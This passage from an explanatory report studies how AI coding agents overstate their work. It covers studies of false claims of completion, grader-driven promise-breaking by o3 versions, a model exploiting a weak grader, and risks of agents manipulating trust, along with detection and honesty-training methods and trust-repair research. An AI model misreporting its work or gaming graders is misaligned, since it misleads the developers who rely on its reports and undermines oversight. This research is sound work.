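These cases can't show how common unfaithful claims are, because they include only the ones that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Yang and colleagues therefore took a separate random sample of sessions and checked one report from each against the agent's records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, so the figure may not hold for private companies.

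### Why the rates are not comparable

The 80.4% and 37.24% figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that agents are twice as honest in real work as in tests. The first is a share of incomplete reviews, and the second is a share of all reports. OverclaimBench measures only whether an agent disclosed unread files, and it counts silence as misleading. Yang and colleagues considered every kind of claim about the work but didn't count silence. The tasks and the mix of models also differed. Agents made an explicit false claim in 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs, which is close to Yang's figure, but the two measures aren't equivalent.

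In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of them. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but objections of all kinds became less frequent, so inaccurate reports may have grown only relative to other problems. The rise was also not statistically significant when they analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately.

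How often agents falsely claim success also depends on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the actual outcomes on existing tests. In simulated customer service, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures when only the agent could act, but in 3% when the customer could act too. Perhaps an agent is less likely to claim success when the customer can see that the fix hasn't worked.

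### Why agents overclaim

Some false reports are ordinary mistakes. The agent in the database case seems to have assumed that its change worked. An agent also writes its progress messages from whatever is in its context, which may include old checklists and summaries of earlier attempts (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026), so these messages aren't independent observations of the work.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training also contributes. An agent that says it has finished an easy task usually has, but a long and tedious task takes much more effort to finish and no more effort to report as finished. If the training grader sees only the agent's summary, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always completed them and never learned to distinguish doing the work from saying it had.

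Graders can misjudge whether an agent succeeded. Advani had five language models judge whether agents' claims of success were true. On the customer service tests, their AUROC never exceeded 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and confident closing language tended to sway them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

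In a coding task, each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes, and it followed them even when company leaders wanted the opposite. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a regulatory report.

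This is good evidence that training can have such an effect, but only indirect evidence about overclaiming. It comes from one training run, and the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. The tasks also forced a choice between honesty and success, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could have finished the review or admitted that they hadn't. More direct support comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

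### Checking claims against records

An agent's records often show whether the claims in its report are true, so software can check the report before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on the language model GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each one with the agent's earlier records, and gives a verdict with the evidence for it. Its instructions draw on the four kinds of false claim in the table above.

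The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims they had checked by hand. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference, and the simple question did not. FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one in eleven of its alarms was false. Its real accuracy could be lower, because the team that designed it also decided which claims were unfaithful, so the detector and the labels may share some errors.

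Simpler methods can help decide which reports need a closer look. Advani's programs, which rely on word frequencies, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the customer service tests and 0.95 on a set of coding tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking the state of the project itself. It describes a case in which the software coordinating several agents started them from the wrong version of a project, and an automatic check stopped one agent from saving its work there.

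### Linking each claim to its evidence

Agents could also write reports that are easier to check. Yang and colleagues propose that whenever an agent claims success, it should state which version of the work it means, the conditions of any test, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A better report would have said that the plugin started in a test with a stand-in, in 19 milliseconds, and that startup in the real program was still unchecked.

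The 2026 industry paper *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that helps run product experiments. It credits trust in the agent partly to an enforced "report contract", a set of rules for what the agent reports. Reliability fell where the contract didn't apply.

Showing evidence beside an agent's claim helps only readers who can interpret it. One agent in Yang's study ran a code checker, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean". The line shows only that the check ran, and a later check found a formatting error. Yang and colleagues think showing the line beside the claim would have exposed the problem, but many readers would probably take "No fixes applied" to mean nothing was wrong. Tests have a related weakness. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent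 Research* (2026), developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI for code, so the tests tend to come from the AI too.

### Training models to admit shortfalls

Another approach is to reward honest reports separately from good work. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model gives its normal answer and then, on request, writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cut corners gets more reward if it admits it.

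In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those numbers, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. If it broke instructions in half of its answers, it failed to confess in about 9% of those cases, but if it broke them in only a tenth of its answers, it failed to confess in 44%.

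In an experiment with a grader that was easy to fool, the model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers. Its confessions still became more accurate, apparently because admitting this was the easiest way to earn the honesty reward.

OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept. Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and in most of the cases they missed, the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. The agent in the database case might not have known it had anything to confess until the user reported the same errors again.

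*Split Personality Training* (2026) develops the idea by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. These weights are switched off while the model does its main work, so training them can't make that work worse. The paper also cites a method by Li and colleagues that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. After this training, the models also admitted to hidden goals in more adversarial tests.

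Honesty training doesn't necessarily carry over to ordinary work reports. After finding that o3 made false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models, which came out later, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

### What accurate reports do to trust

Developers don't believe everything agents tell them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools but nearly half did not trust the output. It also cites research suggesting that developers keep adjusting their trust as they check an agent's work.

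Others are willing to skip the checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature, then rated on a five-point scale how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two of them (35%) chose 4 or 5. Their answers may not predict what they would do with a real review, or what developers would do with code.

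None of this shows how the accuracy of reports affects trust. In the conversations Yang and colleagues studied, users expressed dissatisfaction in reaction to problems they had already found, and Yang and colleagues say that this isn't evidence of a change in trust. They also haven't tested whether FaithDetector or evidence-linked reports would change what developers accept.

Accurate reports could put an agent at a disadvantage. People accept answers less often when an AI hedges, so they may also prefer an agent that claims a complete review to one that lists the files it didn't read. They would have reason to change their minds only if they checked the work or later found something their preferred agent had missed. Researchers could test this by giving developers either an overstated or an accurate report on the same work and recording what they check and accept.

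## Can an agent regain trust after a mistake?

An agent can usually regain some trust by working reliably again. Apologies and explanations can speed this up, but on average they help only a little. Warning people that a mistake is possible can also reduce the loss of trust. Apologies, explanations and warnings don't make the agent more reliable, so an agent may regain trust it doesn't deserve.

### A simple model of trust over time

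Suppose a colleague starts with no idea how reliable an agent is and revises their estimate after every task. A standard formula for doing this is

estimated reliability = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Before any trials, the estimate is 0.5. After eight successes and two failures, it is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. One more failure lowers it to 9 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.69, and three more successes bring it back to 0.75. But if the person counts that failure as three, the estimate falls to 9 ÷ 15 = 0.60, and the agent needs nine more successes to return to 0.75.

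*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses a more general version of this model. Trust is α ÷ (α + β), where each success adds a weight w_s to α and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The simple formula is the case where α and β both start at 1 and both weights are 1. Guo and Yang fitted the model to trust ratings from 39 people, who looked for threats with the help of four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most of them, failures had a larger weight than successes.

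With a fixed reliability r, trust in this model eventually settles at

r × w_s ÷ (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and a person always counts each failure three times, their trust settles at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.57, and more experience won't raise it to 0.8. The extra weight may still be sensible when someone is deciding whether to rely on the agent, because a failure can do more harm than a success does good.

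Not everyone's trust changes so steadily. Guo and Yang distinguish "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust roughly follows the model, from "oscillators", whose trust swings widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stays low. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same three groups in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. The disbelievers in that study were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others, and had expected less of the robot.

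The model also includes only successes and failures, but people's trust depends on how sure the agent was when it failed, why it failed and what it said afterwards.

### The lasting cost of confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study whether trust recovers after an AI makes confident errors. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome. Because they could also bet that an answer was wrong, the bets reflect how far they relied on the AI's stated confidence.

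For one group, the AI's confidence was informative throughout, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. A second group saw ten questions like these, then five wrong answers with a confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more ordinary questions. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%.

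The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

The drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant. After five errors, bets had hardly recovered by the end of the game, although the AI's confidence had been reliable again for a long time. Participants had good reason to be wary, since they couldn't know that the confident errors were over, but their caution cost them money. Bets also fell, though by less, when the AI was unsure of answers that were right.

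These results strengthen the practical case against exaggerating an AI's confidence, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did to improve people's decisions.

### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes four things a robot can say after a mistake and how each is supposed to work. The examples come from simulated warehouse tasks in *Robots who goof* (University of Michigan School of Information) and *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023).

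| Signal | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | The person forgives the robot |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | The person understands what happened |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | The person blames something else |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | The person thinks about the future instead of the past |

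Someone who follows the counting model should change their estimate only if the words help predict future reliability, as an explanation could. If the robot misread a label because its camera was dirty, and someone has since cleaned it, the old failure matters less. If it misreads only labels in small print, its colleague knows which boxes to check. The explanation in the table gives no sign that the cause was fixed and doesn't identify which boxes need checking.

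In 2025 Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies, with a total of 3,763 participants, that compared attempts to repair trust with making no attempt. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was small and Esterwood judged it too small to matter in practice.

Repeated mistakes make trust harder to repair. In an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and used one of the four strategies. None of the strategies fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and Esterwood reports that denials consistently did worst. The experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it can't show whether a strategy worked after the first mistake and later stopped working.

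*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* measured trust before and after each mistake. Its 400 participants checked ten boxes that a robot picked from a stack. In four of the five groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. It then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. In the fifth group, it made no mistakes.

Apologies and denials worked better on people who had rated the robot beforehand as more capable of having feelings. For each extra point on that scale, trust held up better by 0.44 points after an apology and 0.32 points after a denial. Promises showed no such pattern. All four error-prone robots were equally reliable, so this difference came from what people believed about the robot's mind.

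Promising not to repeat a mistake is risky, because a robot that does repeat it has also broken its word. The warehouse robot did this twice. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a broken promise reduced trust in a robot more than a mistake after a simpler repair did. Actions may repair trust better than words. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let people down, and offering compensation was the most effective repair.

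Kox and colleagues (2021) found that an apology repaired trust best when it included both regret and an explanation, as Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) report in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*.

### When the robot chose to let someone down

Sometimes an agent loses trust because of a decision, not an error. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help. It told half of the players "I'm busy" and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, it really was helping someone else and came back after 30 seconds.

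Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game.

| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Measuring trust only straight after the refusal would have made the explanation seem useless. A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker evidence that explaining helped, because scores fell by about six points out of 100 in both groups.

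The players were probably right to trust the robot again, since it had a good reason for its choice and told the truth about it. But in *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining an error restored every aspect of perceived trustworthiness, while explaining a harmful choice restored only perceived ability. People still doubted the robot's benevolence and integrity, perhaps because the explanation confirmed that it had acted deliberately.

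### Warning beforehand or apologising afterwards

The 2022 study by Kox and colleagues tested a warning and an apology in the same experiment. Participants watched videos of two house searches, each with a different drone that advised them whether the way ahead was safe. Only one drone stated its certainty, for example "with 70% certainty". On the second floor, each drone wrongly reported that the way was clear, and participants met a thief or a smoking bomb. Half of the participants then got an apology with an explanation, such as a faulty camera signal.

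Among 64 civilians, average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 on a six-point scale after the mistake. They had trusted the drone that stated its certainty as much as the one that didn't, but after the mistake they trusted it 0.43 points more. Trust later rose by 0.80 points with an apology and by 0.34 without one, so the apology added about 0.46. Stating certainty and apologizing therefore had effects of similar size, and neither strengthened the other. Even without an apology, trust rose somewhat before participants had learned whether the drone's next piece of advice was right.

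The results were different for 65 soldiers. Overall, they put slightly more trust in the drone that stated its certainty, but neither signal significantly changed how trust fell or recovered. Some explained that saying "I was wrong" is normal in the military but saying "I am sorry" is unusual.

People can act on a warning before any harm is done. Kox and colleagues cite a driving experiment that, like Kunze's, found that people took over from an automated car faster when they could see its uncertainty, even though they spent more time on other tasks. The drone's warnings were less useful and mainly made the failure less surprising. It gave its wrong advice with 70% certainty and the rest with 75% to 80%, so people could hardly have known where to be careful.

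An agent could exploit this by expressing the same mild doubt about everything, which would protect its reputation without helping anyone find its mistakes. A warning deserves more credit when it is specific to cases where the agent is likely to fail.

### Following a robot that has already failed

Some people keep relying on a robot after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room. Half saw it navigate badly on the way. Artificial smoke then filled the building and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left the way they had come in. In small follow-up tests, most people still did not take the familiar way out when the robot pointed them to a dark room with no visible exit.

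The counting model would predict that people who had seen the robot fail would rely on it less. Those who followed it anyway may have assumed that a robot built for emergencies would be better at evacuation than at finding a room, or they may have been too hurried to think about its record. They may also have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe, so the result doesn't show that everyone would follow a faulty robot in a real fire.

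The same research group had found almost the opposite in a virtual evacuation, where people lost much of their trust in the robot after one mistake. Apologies, promises and extra information restored trust if the robot offered them when it next asked people to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) also concludes that the success of these repairs depends on timing. But if the robot still couldn't find the exit, a well-timed apology would be more dangerous than a badly timed one, because people would be more likely to follow the robot.

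### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that teams should aim for trust that is good enough for the task at hand, instead of always trying to restore it after a failure. They call this "trust satisficing". In their proposal, the team would repeatedly do the following during a mission:

1. Estimate people's trust from signs such as how often they override the robot, how close they stand to it and where they look.
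2. Work out how much trust the next task requires.
3. If the two don't match, raise trust, lower it or give people more control so that the task requires less trust.

Webb and Hunt would have a person take more control of a drone that has become unreliable and is flying near civilians. They would let a slow rover map an empty building on its own if the team trusted it. They would also have people make decisions about values, such as whether to abandon a search to help a civilian.

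Nobody has yet tested this framework as a whole, and some of the measurements are tentative. An earlier experiment with 22 people and two robots found that changes in trust were correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This is weak evidence for letting a robot infer trust from movement in an emergency.

A larger problem is that a task may require more trust than the agent deserves. Take the agent whose record supports an estimate of 0.75, and suppose a recent failure has lowered a colleague's trust in it to 0.60. Good evidence could properly raise that trust to 0.75, but if the task requires 0.80, a person would still have to supervise the agent or take over. An apology that raised trust to 0.80 would let the work continue, but the colleague would then trust the agent more than its record justifies.

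### The risk of manipulation

An agent that monitors its colleagues' trust and chooses its words to influence that trust could easily manipulate them. Webb and Hunt themselves refer to "trust manipulation strategies". Esterwood and Robert point out that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to think a robot has feelings, which many scholars consider deceptive. They also warn that if an incapable robot repairs trust successfully, people will trust it when they shouldn't.

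*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, March 2026) shows how much an agent's manner can matter. In this pilot study, people worked with a small robot to solve a mystery about a missing machine. One version of the robot only answered questions and checked in after long silences. The other responded to signs of frustration, offered encouragement and suggested ways forward.

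The main analysis covered 24 people. Those with the responsive robot rated it 67 out of 100 on one trust scale, compared with 39 for the neutral robot, and 77 on another, compared with 59. Their answers were not reliably more accurate (66% correct, compared with 60% with the neutral robot). The responsive robot gave more helpful guidance, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. A study this small could also have missed a real gain in accuracy.

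Heron and Lau excluded five people whose speech the robot mostly failed to recognize. When they included these people, the estimated advantage of encouragement fell from about 13–15 points to about 7 and was no longer certain. Encouragement seems to do little for trust when the robot can't understand what people are saying.

The best reply to the manipulation objection is that agents can't avoid influencing trust. Even when the firefighting robot said only "I'm busy", it influenced trust, because players were left to suspect that it had abandoned them. Its fuller explanation changed their minds by giving them a true and relevant fact. On this view, managing trust is acceptable when the agent openly gives people information that makes their judgement more accurate, including information that lowers their trust.

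That reply would justify an honest warning about a failing camera, but not an apology that implies regret the robot doesn't feel. It also depends on someone knowing how trustworthy the agent is. Agents often can't tell which of their answers are wrong, and many misreport their own work, so they shouldn't decide how much trust they deserve. People could instead base that decision on independent records of the agents' performance.

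If a person has the time and context to take over, the objection applies least to handing them control, because doing so doesn't require changing anyone's opinion of the agent.

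## Which signals are good evidence of trustworthiness, and which can any system imitate?

A signal is good evidence of trustworthiness if trustworthy agents give it much more often than untrustworthy ones do. Records can be good evidence if someone other than the agent keeps and checks them. Friendly voices, fluent explanations and promises usually aren't, because almost any system can easily produce them.

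### Hidden qualities and visible signs

In "Trust in Signs" (2001), Bacharach and Gambetta start from the fact that nobody can see whether another person is honest or means well. As Beckert (2005) explains in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, they call these hidden qualities krypta, and use manifesta for the signs an observer can see, such as clothes, body language, words or a company's logo. People have to judge krypta from manifesta, which someone who lacks the qualities may still be able to copy.

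Beckert describes the temptation to fake trustworthiness as a game between two parties. If the first doesn't trust the second, both get 0. If the first trusts the second and the second honors that trust, both get 1. If the second betrays that trust, the first loses 1 and the second gains 2. Honest and dishonest parties therefore both want to look trustworthy, and the dishonest one has more to gain.

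A sign helps an observer judge an agent only if reliable and unreliable agents show it at different rates. Suppose half of all agents are reliable. If 90% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones show a certain sign, an observer who sees it can be 90% sure that the agent is reliable. If 90% of both show it, the chance is still 50%. To judge whether a pleasant manner or a detailed report is good evidence, the observer therefore needs to know how often unreliable agents show it as well as how often reliable ones do.

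### Signals that cost more to fake

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) offers a theory of when such a difference will last. It considers employers who can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Employers can judge this from a qualification, even one that teaches nothing useful, provided that productive people can get it more easily.

In his example, half the workers are worth 1 to the employer and the other half 2. Counting effort as well as money, y units of education cost the first group y and the second group y ÷ 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1, so the less productive workers won't do it if y* is more than 1, and the more productive workers will if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer's belief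 that workers who meet it are more productive keeps proving correct.

The signal can still be wasteful and leave everyone worse off. Without it, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With it, the less productive workers get 1, and the others get 2 minus their education costs, which also comes to less than 1.5. Agents that had to write long reports just to prove they could might waste their colleagues' time in the same way.

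Suppose being trusted is worth 4 units of effort to an AI agent, which can offer either a checkable record of its work or a friendly tone. A reliable agent can supply the record with 1 unit of effort. An unreliable agent would need 6, because it would have to redo the work properly or forge the evidence.

| Signal | Reliable agent's gain | Unreliable agent's gain | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
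| Checkable record | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 6 = −2 | The agent is reliable |
| Friendly tone | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 | Nothing |

Only the reliable agent supplies the record, while both adopt the friendly tone.

The record works because being trusted is worth 4, which is more than the record costs a reliable agent but less than it costs an unreliable one. If an unreliable agent learned to forge a record for 3, it would gain 1 by doing so. If being trusted were worth 10, even a forgery that cost 6 would be worthwhile. A signal can therefore be good evidence for small jobs and poor evidence for large ones. Beckert also cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's objection that dishonest parties may spend more on looking trustworthy than honest ones do. If trust were worth 4 to the reliable agent but 8 to the unreliable one, both would supply the record.

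Signals can also lose their value over time. Beckert argues that people who want to be trusted learn which signs work and produce more of them, until the signs no longer distinguish anyone. Fluent writing has lost value in a similar way. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* that early translation software often produced awkward sentences. A smooth translation was therefore some evidence of a good system, but language models now write smoothly whether or not they have kept the meaning.

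### When words alone are informative

Most of what an agent tells its colleagues requires no effort or sacrifice to say. Economists call this cheap talk, and it can sometimes be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows her ability, and an employer who can give her a demanding job or an easier one. If she would enjoy the demanding job only with high ability, and would otherwise prefer the easier one, she will tell the truth, because being given the wrong job would be bad for her too. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

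People can generally believe a competent agent's message when the agent would gain nothing by misleading them. Messages about status and next actions are often of this kind. A robot that says "I'm turning left" usually has no reason to make a colleague expect a right turn, since they would collide. "I have finished the review" is different if the agent earns a reward whenever someone accepts its work, because the agent would then benefit from the claim even if it were false.

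Interests often overlap only partly. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an informed party can then still convey something, but only in rough terms. Suppose an agent knows the quality of its work on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and would like people to think it is 0.1 better than it is. Exact figures won't work, because people would subtract 0.1, the agent would then add 0.2, and so on. But two broad messages can work:

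- The agent says "poor" if the quality is below 0.3. People then assume the average for that range, 0.15.
- It says "good" if the quality is 0.3 or more. People then assume 0.65.

An agent whose work is worth 0.2 would like people to believe it is worth 0.3. Saying "poor" leads them to believe 0.15 and saying "good" leads them to believe 0.65, so the agent says "poor", because "good" would exaggerate too much. If its work is worth 0.3, it would like people to believe 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so this is the point at which it switches from "poor" to "good". If the agent wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no division of the scale would work in this example, and people could learn nothing from its words. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, talk is never better than babble when the two sides' interests are directly opposed.

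Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring cheap talk altogether is always logically consistent, but that people sensibly don't. People start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A colleague reading an agent's report can apply this by asking whether an agent that had failed would have written the same thing.

### What a trained model has at stake

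These theories assume a sender that gains from being trusted and gives something up to send signals. A language model earns no salary, and it is unclear whether it wants anything. But Spence's argument doesn't depend on deliberate signalling. He notes that people need not think of their education as a signal, as long as they respond to its costs and rewards. Training also makes a model respond to rewards, by making rewarded outputs more likely.

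In training, a signal is costly if it lowers the model's reward. A false claim does so only if the grader catches it. If the grader rewards reports that look complete, admitting a gap lowers the reward. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 kept or broke promises depending on what it believed its grader wanted, which suggests that such rewards can strongly shape a model's honesty.

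Some signals are also hard to fake because the agent needs ability to produce them. A program that checks mathematical proofs will reject a faulty proof however confidently the agent presents it. Such evidence doesn't depend on the agent's motives, which makes it especially useful for judging machines whose motives nobody understands well. But a valid proof is evidence only about the statement proved. It doesn't show that the agent's next piece of work will be sound, or that the agent proved the statement its colleague had in mind.

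The company that built the agent can also have a stake. Spence designed his model for people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. An AI company sells to the same customers repeatedly, so it can lose business if its agents mislead them. This gives it reason to prevent failures customers will notice, but much less reason to prevent false claims that nobody discovers.

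Economic theories of communication mostly assume either that a party can withhold information but not lie, or that it can lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as the two ends of a range, between which lying is possible but carries a penalty. Honesty training, such as OpenAI's method of rewarding models for confessing, can be seen as an attempt to add such a penalty. Colleagues can't tell from a single sentence by the model whether the attempt worked, so they need evidence of how the model behaves when it would benefit from lying.

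### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can be designed so that an agent does best by stating its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues did this with the Brier penalty, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an agent's answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the agent gets the lowest average penalty by stating a confidence of 0.6.

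- If it says 0.6, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- If it says 0.9, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

In general, if the true chance is p and the agent states c,

expected penalty = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The agent can't change the first part, p(1 − p), by what it says. The second part is the penalty for misstating its confidence, and it is zero only when c equals p. The gap has to be squared because a penalty equal to the gap itself would encourage exaggeration. When p is 0.6, the agent would expect to lose 0.48 by saying 0.6 but only 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

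The Brier penalty is also lower for agents that can distinguish their doubtful answers from their reliable ones. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always reports a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24. Suppose another agent has the same overall accuracy but can identify which half of its answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and which half have a 0.3 chance. If it reports those probabilities, its average penalty is (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 2 = 0.15. A colleague who kept such scores would therefore have a reason to prefer the second agent, even though both are honest.

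The rule stops working properly if the agent also gains from sounding sure. Suppose that training adds a bonus of 0.2 × c because human raters like confident answers. The agent then scores best by stating p + 0.1, so it says 0.7 when the true chance is 0.6. The bonus creates the same mild conflict of interest as in the example with "poor" and "good" work. The rule works only if someone eventually finds out whether each answer was right, which is easy for a weather forecast but hard for advice on strategy. It also rewards an agent for reporting its estimate honestly, which doesn't help much if the estimate is poor.

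### How people read the cues

People seldom work out what a signal takes to produce or why it was sent. The MATCH model, from *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022), describes how people judge a system's trustworthiness from cues in the content it generates, what it reveals about itself and how it interacts. They may examine a cue carefully or apply a rule of thumb, such as "if it explains itself, it must know what it is doing".

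Liao and Sundar recommend that designers choose cues that are warranted, meaning they reflect real trustworthiness, and expensive, meaning they are hard for an untrustworthy system to copy. A cue can have one property without the other. An honest developer's statement that its system passed a safety test is warranted, but a dishonest developer could publish the same sentence. An elaborate robot face may be expensive for everyone to build and still not be evidence that the robot works.

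### Human-like voices, faces and manners

Human-like features are among the easiest cues for a software agent to copy, and they can raise trust. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested this in a driving simulator in *The Mind in the Machine*. Participants drove an ordinary car, rode in a self-driving car, or rode in a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. According to Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, the name, gender and voice were enough to make riders treat the car as having a mind.

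The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust* reports that people in the human-like car said they trusted it more. Their heart rates suggested they were more relaxed during a simulated accident, and afterwards they blamed the car and the people associated with it less. The voice didn't make the car drive better. If people also blame a human-like car less for its own mistakes, they will be slower to learn that it is unsafe. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley explains that a grant from General Motors funded the research and that carmakers have to get people to use self-driving cars. That requires raising trust, which is different from helping people match their trust to how safe the cars are.

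Making a robot or virtual agent seem more human-like or natural has a small effect on trust. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) combined results from 44 studies of trust, with 4,147 participants in total. Each study compared a more human-like or natural version with a more machine-like one. By convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

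| Human-like cue | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.10–0.12 |
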